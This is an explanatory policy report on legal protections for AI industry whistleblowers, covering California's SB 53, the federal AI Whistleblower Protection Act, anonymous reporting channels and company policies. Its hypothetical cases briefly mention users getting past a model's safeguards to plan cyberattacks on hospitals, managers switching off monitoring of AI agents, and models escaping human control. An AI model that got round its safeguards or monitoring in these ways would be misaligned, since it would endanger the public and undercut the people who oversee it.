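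In September 2024, William Saunders, who had signed the right-to-warn letter, described OpenAI's exit agreements to a US Senate committee. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed as co-lead of its AI ethics team, testified at the same hearing. That month, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047, but he vetoed it.

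There is no public sign that staff threatened to resign or stop work over either bill. They helped explain why AI whistleblowers needed a law, but no organised group of employees appears to have taken part when the terms narrowed in September 2025, whereas companies had lobbyists in Sacramento.

### The first year of enforcement

California's biggest case against an AI company so far does not seem to rest on SB 53. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described this as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. On 16 November he sued, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California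 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

SB 53 may be poorly suited to what Bonta wants. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 lets him seek fines but does not expressly provide for either of those remedies. He would also have to prove that OpenAI broke a specific duty, such as the duty to follow its own framework.

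The case could still give insiders a reason to use their whistleblower rights. Bonta's office says it does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, and it has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California law protects an OpenAI employee who responds if she has reasonable cause to believe her information reveals a violation, even if she is not a covered employee.

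By December 2026 there was no public sign of a penalty under SB 53 or a court ruling on its retaliation rules, and there were no official figures on employee disclosures or safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized annual reports on disclosures by covered employees, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents. If the number of disclosures is low, it will be hard to tell whether employees saw little danger or were afraid to report it.

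### As companies need fewer people

SB 53 has advantages over a company policy or a collective agreement. The company cannot withdraw it, and one employee can use it without support from her colleagues. But the company decides which employees are responsible for safety risks. As AI takes over research, a company could assign the monitoring of its models to AI systems supervised by a few loyal managers, or to a contractor. This would not break any rule, but it might leave hardly anyone both willing to report a danger and legally protected for doing so. The company would still have to follow its framework and report incidents, but the Attorney General would depend heavily on the company's own account of whether it had.

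Federal preemption could also displace the law. A smaller problem is that nobody has to review which employees it protects. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers by 1 January 2027, but its task does not include the definition of a covered employee. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

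Staff could campaign for an amendment that extends the law's whistleblower protection to everyone who works on frontier models, including contractors and outside evaluators. In the meantime, they could ask their company to promise the same protection by contract and to let people report dangers below the law's threshold.

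## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress could override SB 53, but it could also protect AI workers better than California does. Under the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), no American employer could punish a worker for telling the government about a serious danger from AI. This protection would apply even if the danger was far below California's threshold and involved no violation of the law. Senators introduced the bill in May 2025. Congress had not passed it by the start of December 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

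### Who the bill would protect, and for what

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum for a company's revenue or computing power and doesn't limit protection to certain jobs, so an engineer who makes training runs faster would have the same rights as a safety researcher. But the bill defines an employer as somebody who pays a person for work, so an outside evaluator from METR might have no claim against an AI company that doesn't pay her.

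The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone for making a report, or changing the terms of their "post-employment" for that reason. The post-employment protection could be useful in an industry that pays people in shares. If a company stopped a former engineer from selling her shares because she had gone to a regulator, she could argue that this was retaliation.

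Workers could report two kinds of problem:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire AI that is about as capable as the best available. The bill does not require any minimum amount of harm.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

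The term "AI violation" is misleading because a company can commit one without breaking any law. The person reporting it needs only to reasonably believe that she is right.

The bill doesn't define "substantial and specific danger," but the law protecting federal employees has used the same phrase for decades. Courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Teresa Chambers, a chief of the US Park Police, had warned that she had too few officers. In the case she brought, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. Chambers eventually won her job back.

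A researcher whose tests repeatedly show that a current model can help someone sabotage a water plant would probably meet this standard. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill to leave out highly speculative future harms, so a researcher who fears that models will escape human control in five years probably would not meet it, even if she is right.

The wording about a company's failure to respond causes another problem. If a researcher finds a danger on Monday and tells a senator on Tuesday, her employer can argue that it had no time to respond. SB 53 has no such condition for dangers above its threshold. Under the federal bill, she would be safer telling a manager first and recording the answer, although the bill doesn't require this.

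### Whom they could tell

The bill would protect a worker who reports a problem to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or deal with it. SB 53 leaves unclear whether reports to Congress are protected. Neither the bill nor SB 53 protects someone who goes to a journalist or an independent safety organisation.

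The bill protects only "lawful" acts, which could exclude some disclosures of trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that since 2016 federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity. Her employer could then argue that she acted unlawfully by handing over confidential test results, and that the bill therefore doesn't protect her. A court might well reject this argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the matter by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

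### One report under two laws

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that users can easily get past her company's new model's safeguards and have it plan effective cyberattacks on hospitals. She thinks one attack could kill 20 people and do $40 million of damage. Her managers add a filter that she considers easy to bypass, and release the model. The company has run every test it promised and made no false statements, so it has broken no law. She complains to her manager and then to a federal cybersecurity agency, and the company fires her.

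| | California law | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Is she someone the law protects? | Yes, probably as a covered employee | Yes |
| Does the danger qualify? | No. The expected harm is below SB 53's threshold, and a person directs the attack | Probably, if she reasonably believes that the danger is substantial and specific and the filter inadequate |
| Does the law protect her complaint to her manager? | No | Probably |
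| Does it protect her report to the agency? | No | Probably |
| Would it protect her if she went to a journalist? | No | No |

California's general whistleblower statute doesn't help her either, because she has no violation to report. She could sue under the common-law rule against dismissals that violate public policy, but LawAI warns that even lawyers often can't predict whether such a claim will succeed.

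Both SB 53 and S. 1792 could protect her if her tests showed that the model might carry out such attacks by itself and kill hundreds of people at once. She might then prefer SB 53, because under it she wouldn't have to show that the company had responded badly, and she could ask a judge for a temporary order before the trial. S. 1792 has no clause displacing state law, so she could use both.

### Making a complaint

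Under S. 1792, a whistleblower would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure from a law for airline workers, which has the same two-step burden of proof as SB 53. If the Labor Department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

A whistleblower would have only 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, because S. 1792 doesn't replace the deadline in the airline law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for bringing a claim, but in the bill those six years apply to the lawsuit. A researcher who waited a year would probably lose the right to file the complaint, and with it the right to sue.

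If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. For example, if she had earned $300,000 a year and then spent two years in a job paying $200,000 a year, she would have lost $200,000 and would receive $400,000 plus interest. Her unvested shares might be worth far more, but the bill doesn't mention shares, so she would have to persuade a court to count them as back pay or as part of her other losses.

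No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a whistleblower into private arbitration before she sought relief. This improves on SB 53, which leaves arbitration agreements in place. Under the bill, OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped anyone from making a protected report, though it could still have banned public criticism.

### How often such complaints succeed

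The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron fraud, uses the same complaint procedure for employees of listed companies who report fraud. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Labor Department investigators found for the employee in only 3.6% of cases, and administrative judges did so in 6.5% of appeals. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Many employees lost on legal points, such as a missed deadline, before anyone seriously considered why their employer had dismissed them.

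The figures did not improve quickly. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2008 that the government had ruled for whistleblowers in 17 of 1,273 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, or 1.3%.

However, formal rulings understate how many whistleblowers get something from their complaints. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that about a fifth of the whistleblower cases the Labor Department closed in fiscal year 2007, under all the laws it enforced, ended well for the whistleblower, nearly always through a settlement. We also can't infer from low success rates how many complaints deserved to succeed, or count the employers who didn't retaliate because the law existed.

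Even a strong case can take more than a decade. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, in 2012 after he complained of pressure to slant his reports. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court threw out the award because the trial court had not required him to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require such proof. That ruling would help AI workers too, since S. 1792 uses the same burdens of proof. But in 2025, 13 years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial because of a different jury instruction.

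These odds make the doubled back pay less generous than it looks. If the researcher has a one-in-five chance of getting the full $400,000, her claim is worth $80,000 on average, less than half of the $200,000 she lost. Compensation for other harm would raise that average, but most settlements are probably for less than the full amount.

Congress strengthened Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010 by extending the deadline for complaints from 90 to 180 days, making clear that the law covered subsidiaries, and banning forced arbitration. S. 1792 also bans forced arbitration, and its broad definition of an employer should avoid most disputes over subsidiaries. But it returns to the 90-day deadline, which seems like an oversight that a one-line amendment could fix.

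### How the bill stalled

Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The official record shows that it went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

Senator Grassley could not schedule a vote on his own bill because it was referred to the Senate's labour committee and he chaired the Judiciary Committee. Later that year, his office announced that 22 groups had written to the labour committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. A year after the bill's introduction, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still showed no action since the referral.

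In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But in July the defence bill stalled in the Senate over a dispute unrelated to whistleblowers. Picon (2026) reported in *Democrats block NDAA with wind permitting language* that senators voted 50 to 46 for the bill in a procedural vote that required 60, because most Democrats withheld their support in protest at the Iran war.

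Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure skips the usual debate and votes, but any single lawmaker can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt failed, and there is no public sign of who objected or why.

Senator Rand Paul did give reasons for blocking a different AI bill that month, when John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to require an emergency off switch in advanced AI models. Paul said Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would need a switch in software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection is poor evidence of what he or anyone else thinks about whistleblowers, because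 S. 1792 doesn't require anybody to build anything.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Until they take over in January, the outgoing Congress could still pass S. 1792 or add its text to the final defence bill. At the start of December, lawmakers were still arguing over that bill's contents, and the public debate was mostly about exports of AI chips.

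Like any bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Cosponsors, committee referrals and letters of support don't carry over. A member of Congress would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and it would start again in committee. Its supporters could use the same text or correct its faults.

The new Congress looks fairly promising for such a bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a House seat, and his plans include protections for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the Democrats' 56 senators are four short of the 60 that most bills need, and President Trump could veto the bill, so support from the Republicans who sponsored S. 1792 still matters. They could lose interest if whistleblower protection becomes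 one item in a large Democratic package.

### The rival bills and preemption

Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

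Sayidali and colleagues consider the draft's own whistleblower protections a step forward "to an extent" but prefer Grassley's, which they call the most robust yet drafted. They credit the current proposals in general with a reasonable-belief standard, protection for both internal and external reports, and limits on forced arbitration.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills and put most of the safety rules in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. It would require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither Crowell & Moring's summary of the act nor the one in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, mentions whistleblower protection. If the act became law without it, the government would have new powers to act on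 a warning, but the person who gave the warning would still depend on state law for protection.

Whether these bills would also weaken state law depends on the part of SB 53. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That clearly covers SB 53's rules on frameworks and incidents. SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive, because it is an employment rule and doesn't obviously fall into any of those categories.

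The three-year block in the Great American AI Act draft is more of a threat. It covers state laws on how developers build models, and a company could argue that a retaliation rule written specifically for frontier developers is one of them. An employee would answer that the rule governs how the company treats its staff. That seems to be the better argument, but she would have to win it in court. Trahan's office has said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which leaves unclear what would happen to their employment provisions.

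Even if the ban on retaliation survived, some employees could lose protection indirectly. An engineer outside the safety team can safely report a skipped test today because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. If federal law displaced that duty, skipping the test would no longer violate state law. California's general statute also protects reports of federal violations, so she would be just as safe if the federal law required companies to follow their safety plans, but worse off if it only required them to write plans.

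By late November, Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to let more protective state laws stand, possibly without Obernolte's support. That version would be much better for Californian staff. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a separate draft by Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models.

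Staff may therefore have to judge a package that offers federal whistleblower rights in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. Obernolte has supported both. S. 1792's protection for reports of danger would still apply if a state safety law were preempted, because it doesn't require that any law was broken. A package that protects only reports of violations would be a bad exchange for the loss of SB 53.

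### Objections and gaps

Few people have argued publicly against S. 1792 on its merits. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial resistance from industry in mid-2025. They point out that the bill requires no testing, licensing or paperwork from companies and only forbids them to retaliate. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a critic of much AI regulation, had reacted favourably to an early version of SB 53. Companies may also have seen no need to oppose a bill that wasn't advancing.

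The White House has been less friendly to state laws of this kind. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill died there. The White House may have opposed the bill because of its other requirements, so this doesn't show that the administration would reject a bill that only protected whistleblowers.

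S. 1792 can fairly be criticized for its very broad definitions. The bill could cover a bank clerk who reports that a loan-scoring system breaks federal lending law, and many other workers who have never trained a model. Employers could face claims that have little to do with dangerous AI. The bill excludes "any common commercial product" with AI inside it, such as a word processor, but a company could claim that this exclusion covers its chatbot once it builds the chatbot into office software. Congress could deal with both problems by protecting reports of danger only when they concern advanced models and by stating that no such model is exempt.

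Supporters of S. 1792 also see gaps in it. LawAI wants any federal law to create a hotline or office for warnings about AI, so that they reach people who can understand them and keep them secure. The bill lists many possible recipients but requires none of them to investigate the danger. It also offers no cash awards. The Labor Department must notify everyone named in a retaliation complaint, including the employer, so nobody can use the complaint process anonymously.

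### What could happen to the law after it passed

A federal statute is hard to repeal for the same reasons this one has been hard to pass. Opponents would need a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. S. 1792 has no expiry date, so its supporters would not have to win those votes again every few years. Its definitions are wide enough to cover bank clerks and hospital staff, so unions and consumer groups would have their own reasons to defend it, even if few AI researchers were left to ask for their help.

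S. 1792 puts its rule on contracts in the statute, so an agency can't withdraw it the way it can withdraw guidance. In 2024, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned employers that broad confidentiality agreements could violate the whistleblower law for consumer finance. It later withdrew the warning, which left the law unchanged but gave employers less reason to rewrite their contracts. A senator tried to overturn the withdrawal in May 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

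Courts can also narrow a law. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform, protected only people who had reported to the SEC, so an employee who had told only his managers lost his case. S. 1792 expressly protects reports to managers, but its undefined terms, such as "appropriately respond", give judges much more room to interpret it narrowly.

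The president can put pressure on state laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order can't repeal SB 53, but a federal lawsuit could tie the law up in court for years. A president who disliked a federal whistleblower law could instead understaff the office that investigates complaints.

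The right to sue after 180 days is the bill's best defence against that kind of neglect. A researcher whose complaint sat unread could take it to a jury, and a lawyer might accept a strong case without payment in advance because an employer that loses has to cover her legal fees. But if a hostile department issued a final decision against her within the 180 days, she could only appeal.

A researcher who sued over her dismissal would have a harder time once AI did most of the research. A company that had cut 90% of its research staff could more easily convince a jury that it would have dismissed her anyway. Even if she won, the court might award lost pay only up to the date her job would have disappeared, and it could hardly reinstate her in a job that no longer existed. The protection for former staff would last longer, since a company can't avoid it by laying people off. A researcher who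 lost her job to automation could still tell Congress what she knew, and the company could not lawfully punish her by blocking the sale of her shares.

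## Anonymous reporting channels

A right to sue helps a worker only after her employer has learned that she reported something and punished her for it. An anonymous channel can keep the employer from finding out. The signatories of the "right to warn" open letter asked AI companies for such a channel in 2024.

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco learns that managers switched off monitoring of the company's internal AI agents for three weeks to save computing power. The company's published safety framework promises continuous monitoring, so this probably violates SB 53. She is one of only six people who work on monitoring. She could report the gap inside the company, to an independent third party, or to a regulator.

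### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. The researcher very likely qualifies, because monitoring AI agents is part of managing the risk of a critical safety incident. If she files a report, the company must update her every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

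The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly reports to the board the channel's most important feature, but it also finds several gaps:

- An employee may use the channel if she reports in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished her.
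- SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out who made a report.
- The company's own lawyers may run the channel, although they have a duty to the company and none to the reporter.
- The company has to open the channel only to covered employees. Others would probably have legal protection if they used it to report a violation, but the company might not let them in. A smaller group of users also makes each one easier to identify.

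If the researcher worked at OpenAI, its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) would let her submit her report through the Integrity Line, which the company's compliance team manages. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify her, and it can send her questions through the line without learning her name.

The next steps depend on how OpenAI classifies the report. The policy lists non-compliance with the company's safety framework as an example of an "AI safety concern", but it counts violations of law and intentional violations of AI safety policies as "misconduct". The monitoring gap could be either. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigate, and normally give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people are already handling the decision. It may also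 take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and it promises an anonymous reporter only a notice when the review is over. To have the report handled as misconduct, the researcher should write that managers knowingly broke the framework and California law.

AIWI noted in January that the policy does not mention the monthly updates or quarterly board reports that SB 53 requires. OpenAI must provide them anyway and may well do so, but an employee relying on the policy would not know to expect them. On the positive side, the policy does not limit the anonymous line to covered employees.

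At Anthropic, reports about breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy go through a platform run by an outside company, NAVEX, which can hide the reporter's name. But the reports then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was co-founder Jared Kaplan when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) appeared. A complaint about him would go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a co-founder.

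### What the companies have published

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its more than 35 signatories include former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out two levels of openness. A company reaches the first by publishing its full policy, and the second by also publishing evidence of how the policy works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many whistleblowers later left.

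AIWI argues that this would do companies little harm, because such policies contain no trade secrets. At least one company objected to the request. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that an AI company he would not name had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter.

The table combines AIWI's findings with companies' answers in *Whistleblowing policies* and scores in *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*, both from the Future of Life Institute (2025).

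| Company | Published by January 2026 | What staff can report, by the company's own account | Policy quality in November 2025, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its full policy | Illegal acts, breaches of its safety framework, other safety concerns, and pressure to suppress concerns | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Only its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The same, plus misleading statements about AI capabilities | 4.7 |
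| Google DeepMind | A general code of conduct, but not its internal whistleblowing policies | The same as Anthropic | 4.9 |
| Meta | At most, parts of its policy | Did not answer the survey | 2.2 |
| xAI | At most, parts of its policy | Illegal acts only | 1.0 |

Google scores highest, but outsiders can't read the policies behind its score, and the institute relies partly on what companies tell it. AIWI cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The scores predate OpenAI's 2026 revision and Anthropic's publication, so they understate what those two companies now offer.

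Meta's policy was easy to find, but it protected few groups of people. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. An employee who knows about that case may not trust Meta's hotline, whatever protections the policy offers. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey.

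No AI company in AIWI's comparison had reached the second level. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have outsiders review it, but that does not commit it to publishing the results. Among 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so AI companies could reasonably do the same. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret by itself, so outsiders would learn more if the company also published anonymous surveys of whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

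### Reporting to an independent third party

The researcher may first want to know whether a three-week gap in monitoring is serious. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. She could describe the problem in general terms without naming her employer. However, the experts could only advise her, and her company would not have to answer them or even know about them.

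A lawyer would learn the employee's name but would normally have to keep it secret. The lawyer could check which laws protect her and send the report to a regulator without naming her. AIWI recommends getting legal advice before raising a high-stakes concern, even inside the company.

Embedded evaluators could do more because they can check a claim against the company's records. But SB 53 doesn't protect reports to them, and they can't order the company to turn the monitoring back on. After October's disputed dismissals at OpenAI, staff may also be afraid to talk to them.

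Staff could ask their company to sign a contract giving a third party the power to receive anonymous reports and see the relevant records. The company would have to reply within a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, and the third party could take an unsatisfactory answer to the whole board. The third party could also offer to hold a report until a second person described the same problem, so that neither would have to come forward alone. Holding reports would suit a slow decline in standards but not an urgent danger.

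### Reporting to a regulator

California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and must refer calls to the appropriate authority. An older state law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 adds no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality. The researcher could withhold her name, but officials might then be unable to ask her questions, and SB 53 does not require them to tell her what they did. If they confirmed that her company had violated its framework, the Attorney General could sue for a penalty.

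The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 it opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the Act. The tool uses encryption and lets people who report anonymously receive updates and answer officials' questions.

The Commission has much stronger powers than California's Attorney General. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

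Also since August, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. To be protected, a reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. If her employer later dismisses her, it must prove it had a reason other than her report. Someone who reported anonymously keeps this protection if her employer identifies her. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, though the directive doesn't clearly impose those deadlines on the AI Office.

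The directive also requires private employers with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers whistleblower protections at companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but Meta declined to sign.

EU whistleblower protection mainly helps people who work in the EU. The researcher in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool, but California's general whistleblower statute covers violations of state and federal law, not European law. She would be safer if she also told the Attorney General that her company had broken its framework. DeepMind's staff in London depend on British whistleblower law, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

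### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what motivates whistleblowers and what happens to them. They drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields, including the person's job, the wrongdoing, the order of reports, any retaliation and the apparent motives. They used interviews and press reports, and left a field blank if the evidence was too thin.

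The blanks explain why many of their results are ranges. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and in three more cases it was unclear, so the share is between 57% and 67%. The other main counts were:

- At least 27 worked for the organisation they reported.
- At least 26 seemed to have a moral motive, though often alongside others. At least ten also had a grudge.
- Half made their first report to somebody outside the organisation, but at least 83% did so with their last.
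- Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, and helped those of 17% to 30%.
- At least 12 doubted that anybody would act on their report.
- Only four sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two lost it.

These figures are weak evidence of how often whistleblowing succeeds, because the sample includes only people whose reports had some effect. Cases also had to be famous enough to appear on a list, which probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers were anonymous. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. Even if the sample were representative, a share of 57% among 30 people would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

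The finding that people move towards outside recipients is more reliable, because Beri and Baker cite earlier research with the same pattern. It suggests that problems will often reach an internal channel before they reach a regulator. AIWI reports that about three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first tried to raise the matter internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. The 95% figure doesn't show how much riskier internal reporting is, because most people report internally anyway, but an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

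Companies also benefit from hearing bad news early. In a 2020 study, which AIWI quotes, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. An AI company should not treat a busy hotline as a sign of failure. The link may not be causal, though, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The study used fines and lawsuits to measure harm, so it can't show whether hotlines prevent dangers that are legal or that nobody has yet noticed.

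### Whether to pay whistleblowers

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects because of their information. Beri and Baker recommend similar or higher awards for AI, since an AI researcher may give up a very well-paid career. They report that the SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They also cite a review of experiments, which found that money makes people more likely to report wrongdoing.

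Their own 30 cases provide only weak support. Money was a motive in eight, but only four of the whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how many others an award would have attracted. It also can't show whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting, and experiments on that question have had conflicting results.

Awards also attract weak reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Awards often come years after the tip, so these figures don't give a success rate. By one estimate, only 30 to 50 people at the SEC sort these reports, which would be at least 500 each per year. Beri and Baker argue that bad tips do little harm if officials can recognise them. If officials often punished innocent companies, firms would have less reason to obey the law.

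Some people might also time or arrange their reports to earn more. An employee could let a violation continue before reporting it, to increase the fine and her share of it. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI programme should do the same. Beri and Baker add that an award must always be smaller than the fine. Otherwise, a company and an employee could stage a violation, collect the award and share the profit.

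The bigger problem for AI is that there may be no large fine to share. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000, which is little to someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares. A person who warned of a danger that broke no law would get nothing, because there would be no fine to share. The state could instead pay a fixed sum when independent experts confirmed a serious danger. That would reward prevention, but officials would need clear criteria to avoid paying for speculation.

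An award need not end anonymity. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer and asks for the whistleblower's name only before it pays.

### How an anonymous reporter gets identified

The researcher's report contains facts that only the six people on the monitoring team are likely to know. If only two of them were in the meeting where managers discussed the gap, mentioning the meeting would narrow the suspects to those two. She could leave it out, but a vaguer report would be easier to dismiss. OpenAI warns in its policy that it may be unable to investigate misconduct reports that are too vague.

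Access logs, which record who opened each file, could expose her too. An anonymous hotline may hide where a message came from, but the logs still show that she opened the monitoring file the evening before. It would be safer to give the dates of the gap and name the records that would confirm it than to attach the file. An investigator could then request the records for the whole of May without revealing that anyone had copied them.

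People also give themselves away by following the usual advice to talk to a colleague or manager first. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal discussion and offers the Integrity Line for those who feel uncomfortable or think an issue needs more attention. By the time the researcher uses the line, her manager may already know that she was worried. Even asking about the rules can attract attention. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn who had attended training on internal reporting. An employee in AIWI's anonymous survey expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

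Even if nobody identifies her, the report may change nothing. Reviewers may accept the managers' explanation that the risk was small and the computing power was needed elsewhere. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy offers no information on appeals and no direct route to the board's safety committee. A company could fix both problems by letting anonymous reporters send unresolved concerns to its board's safety committee and requiring the committee to explain its decisions in writing.

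### When fewer people see the problem

People can report only what they see or hear about. If AI agents run the experiments and other AI systems monitor them, the only people who know about a gap in monitoring might be the manager who ordered it and a few colleagues.

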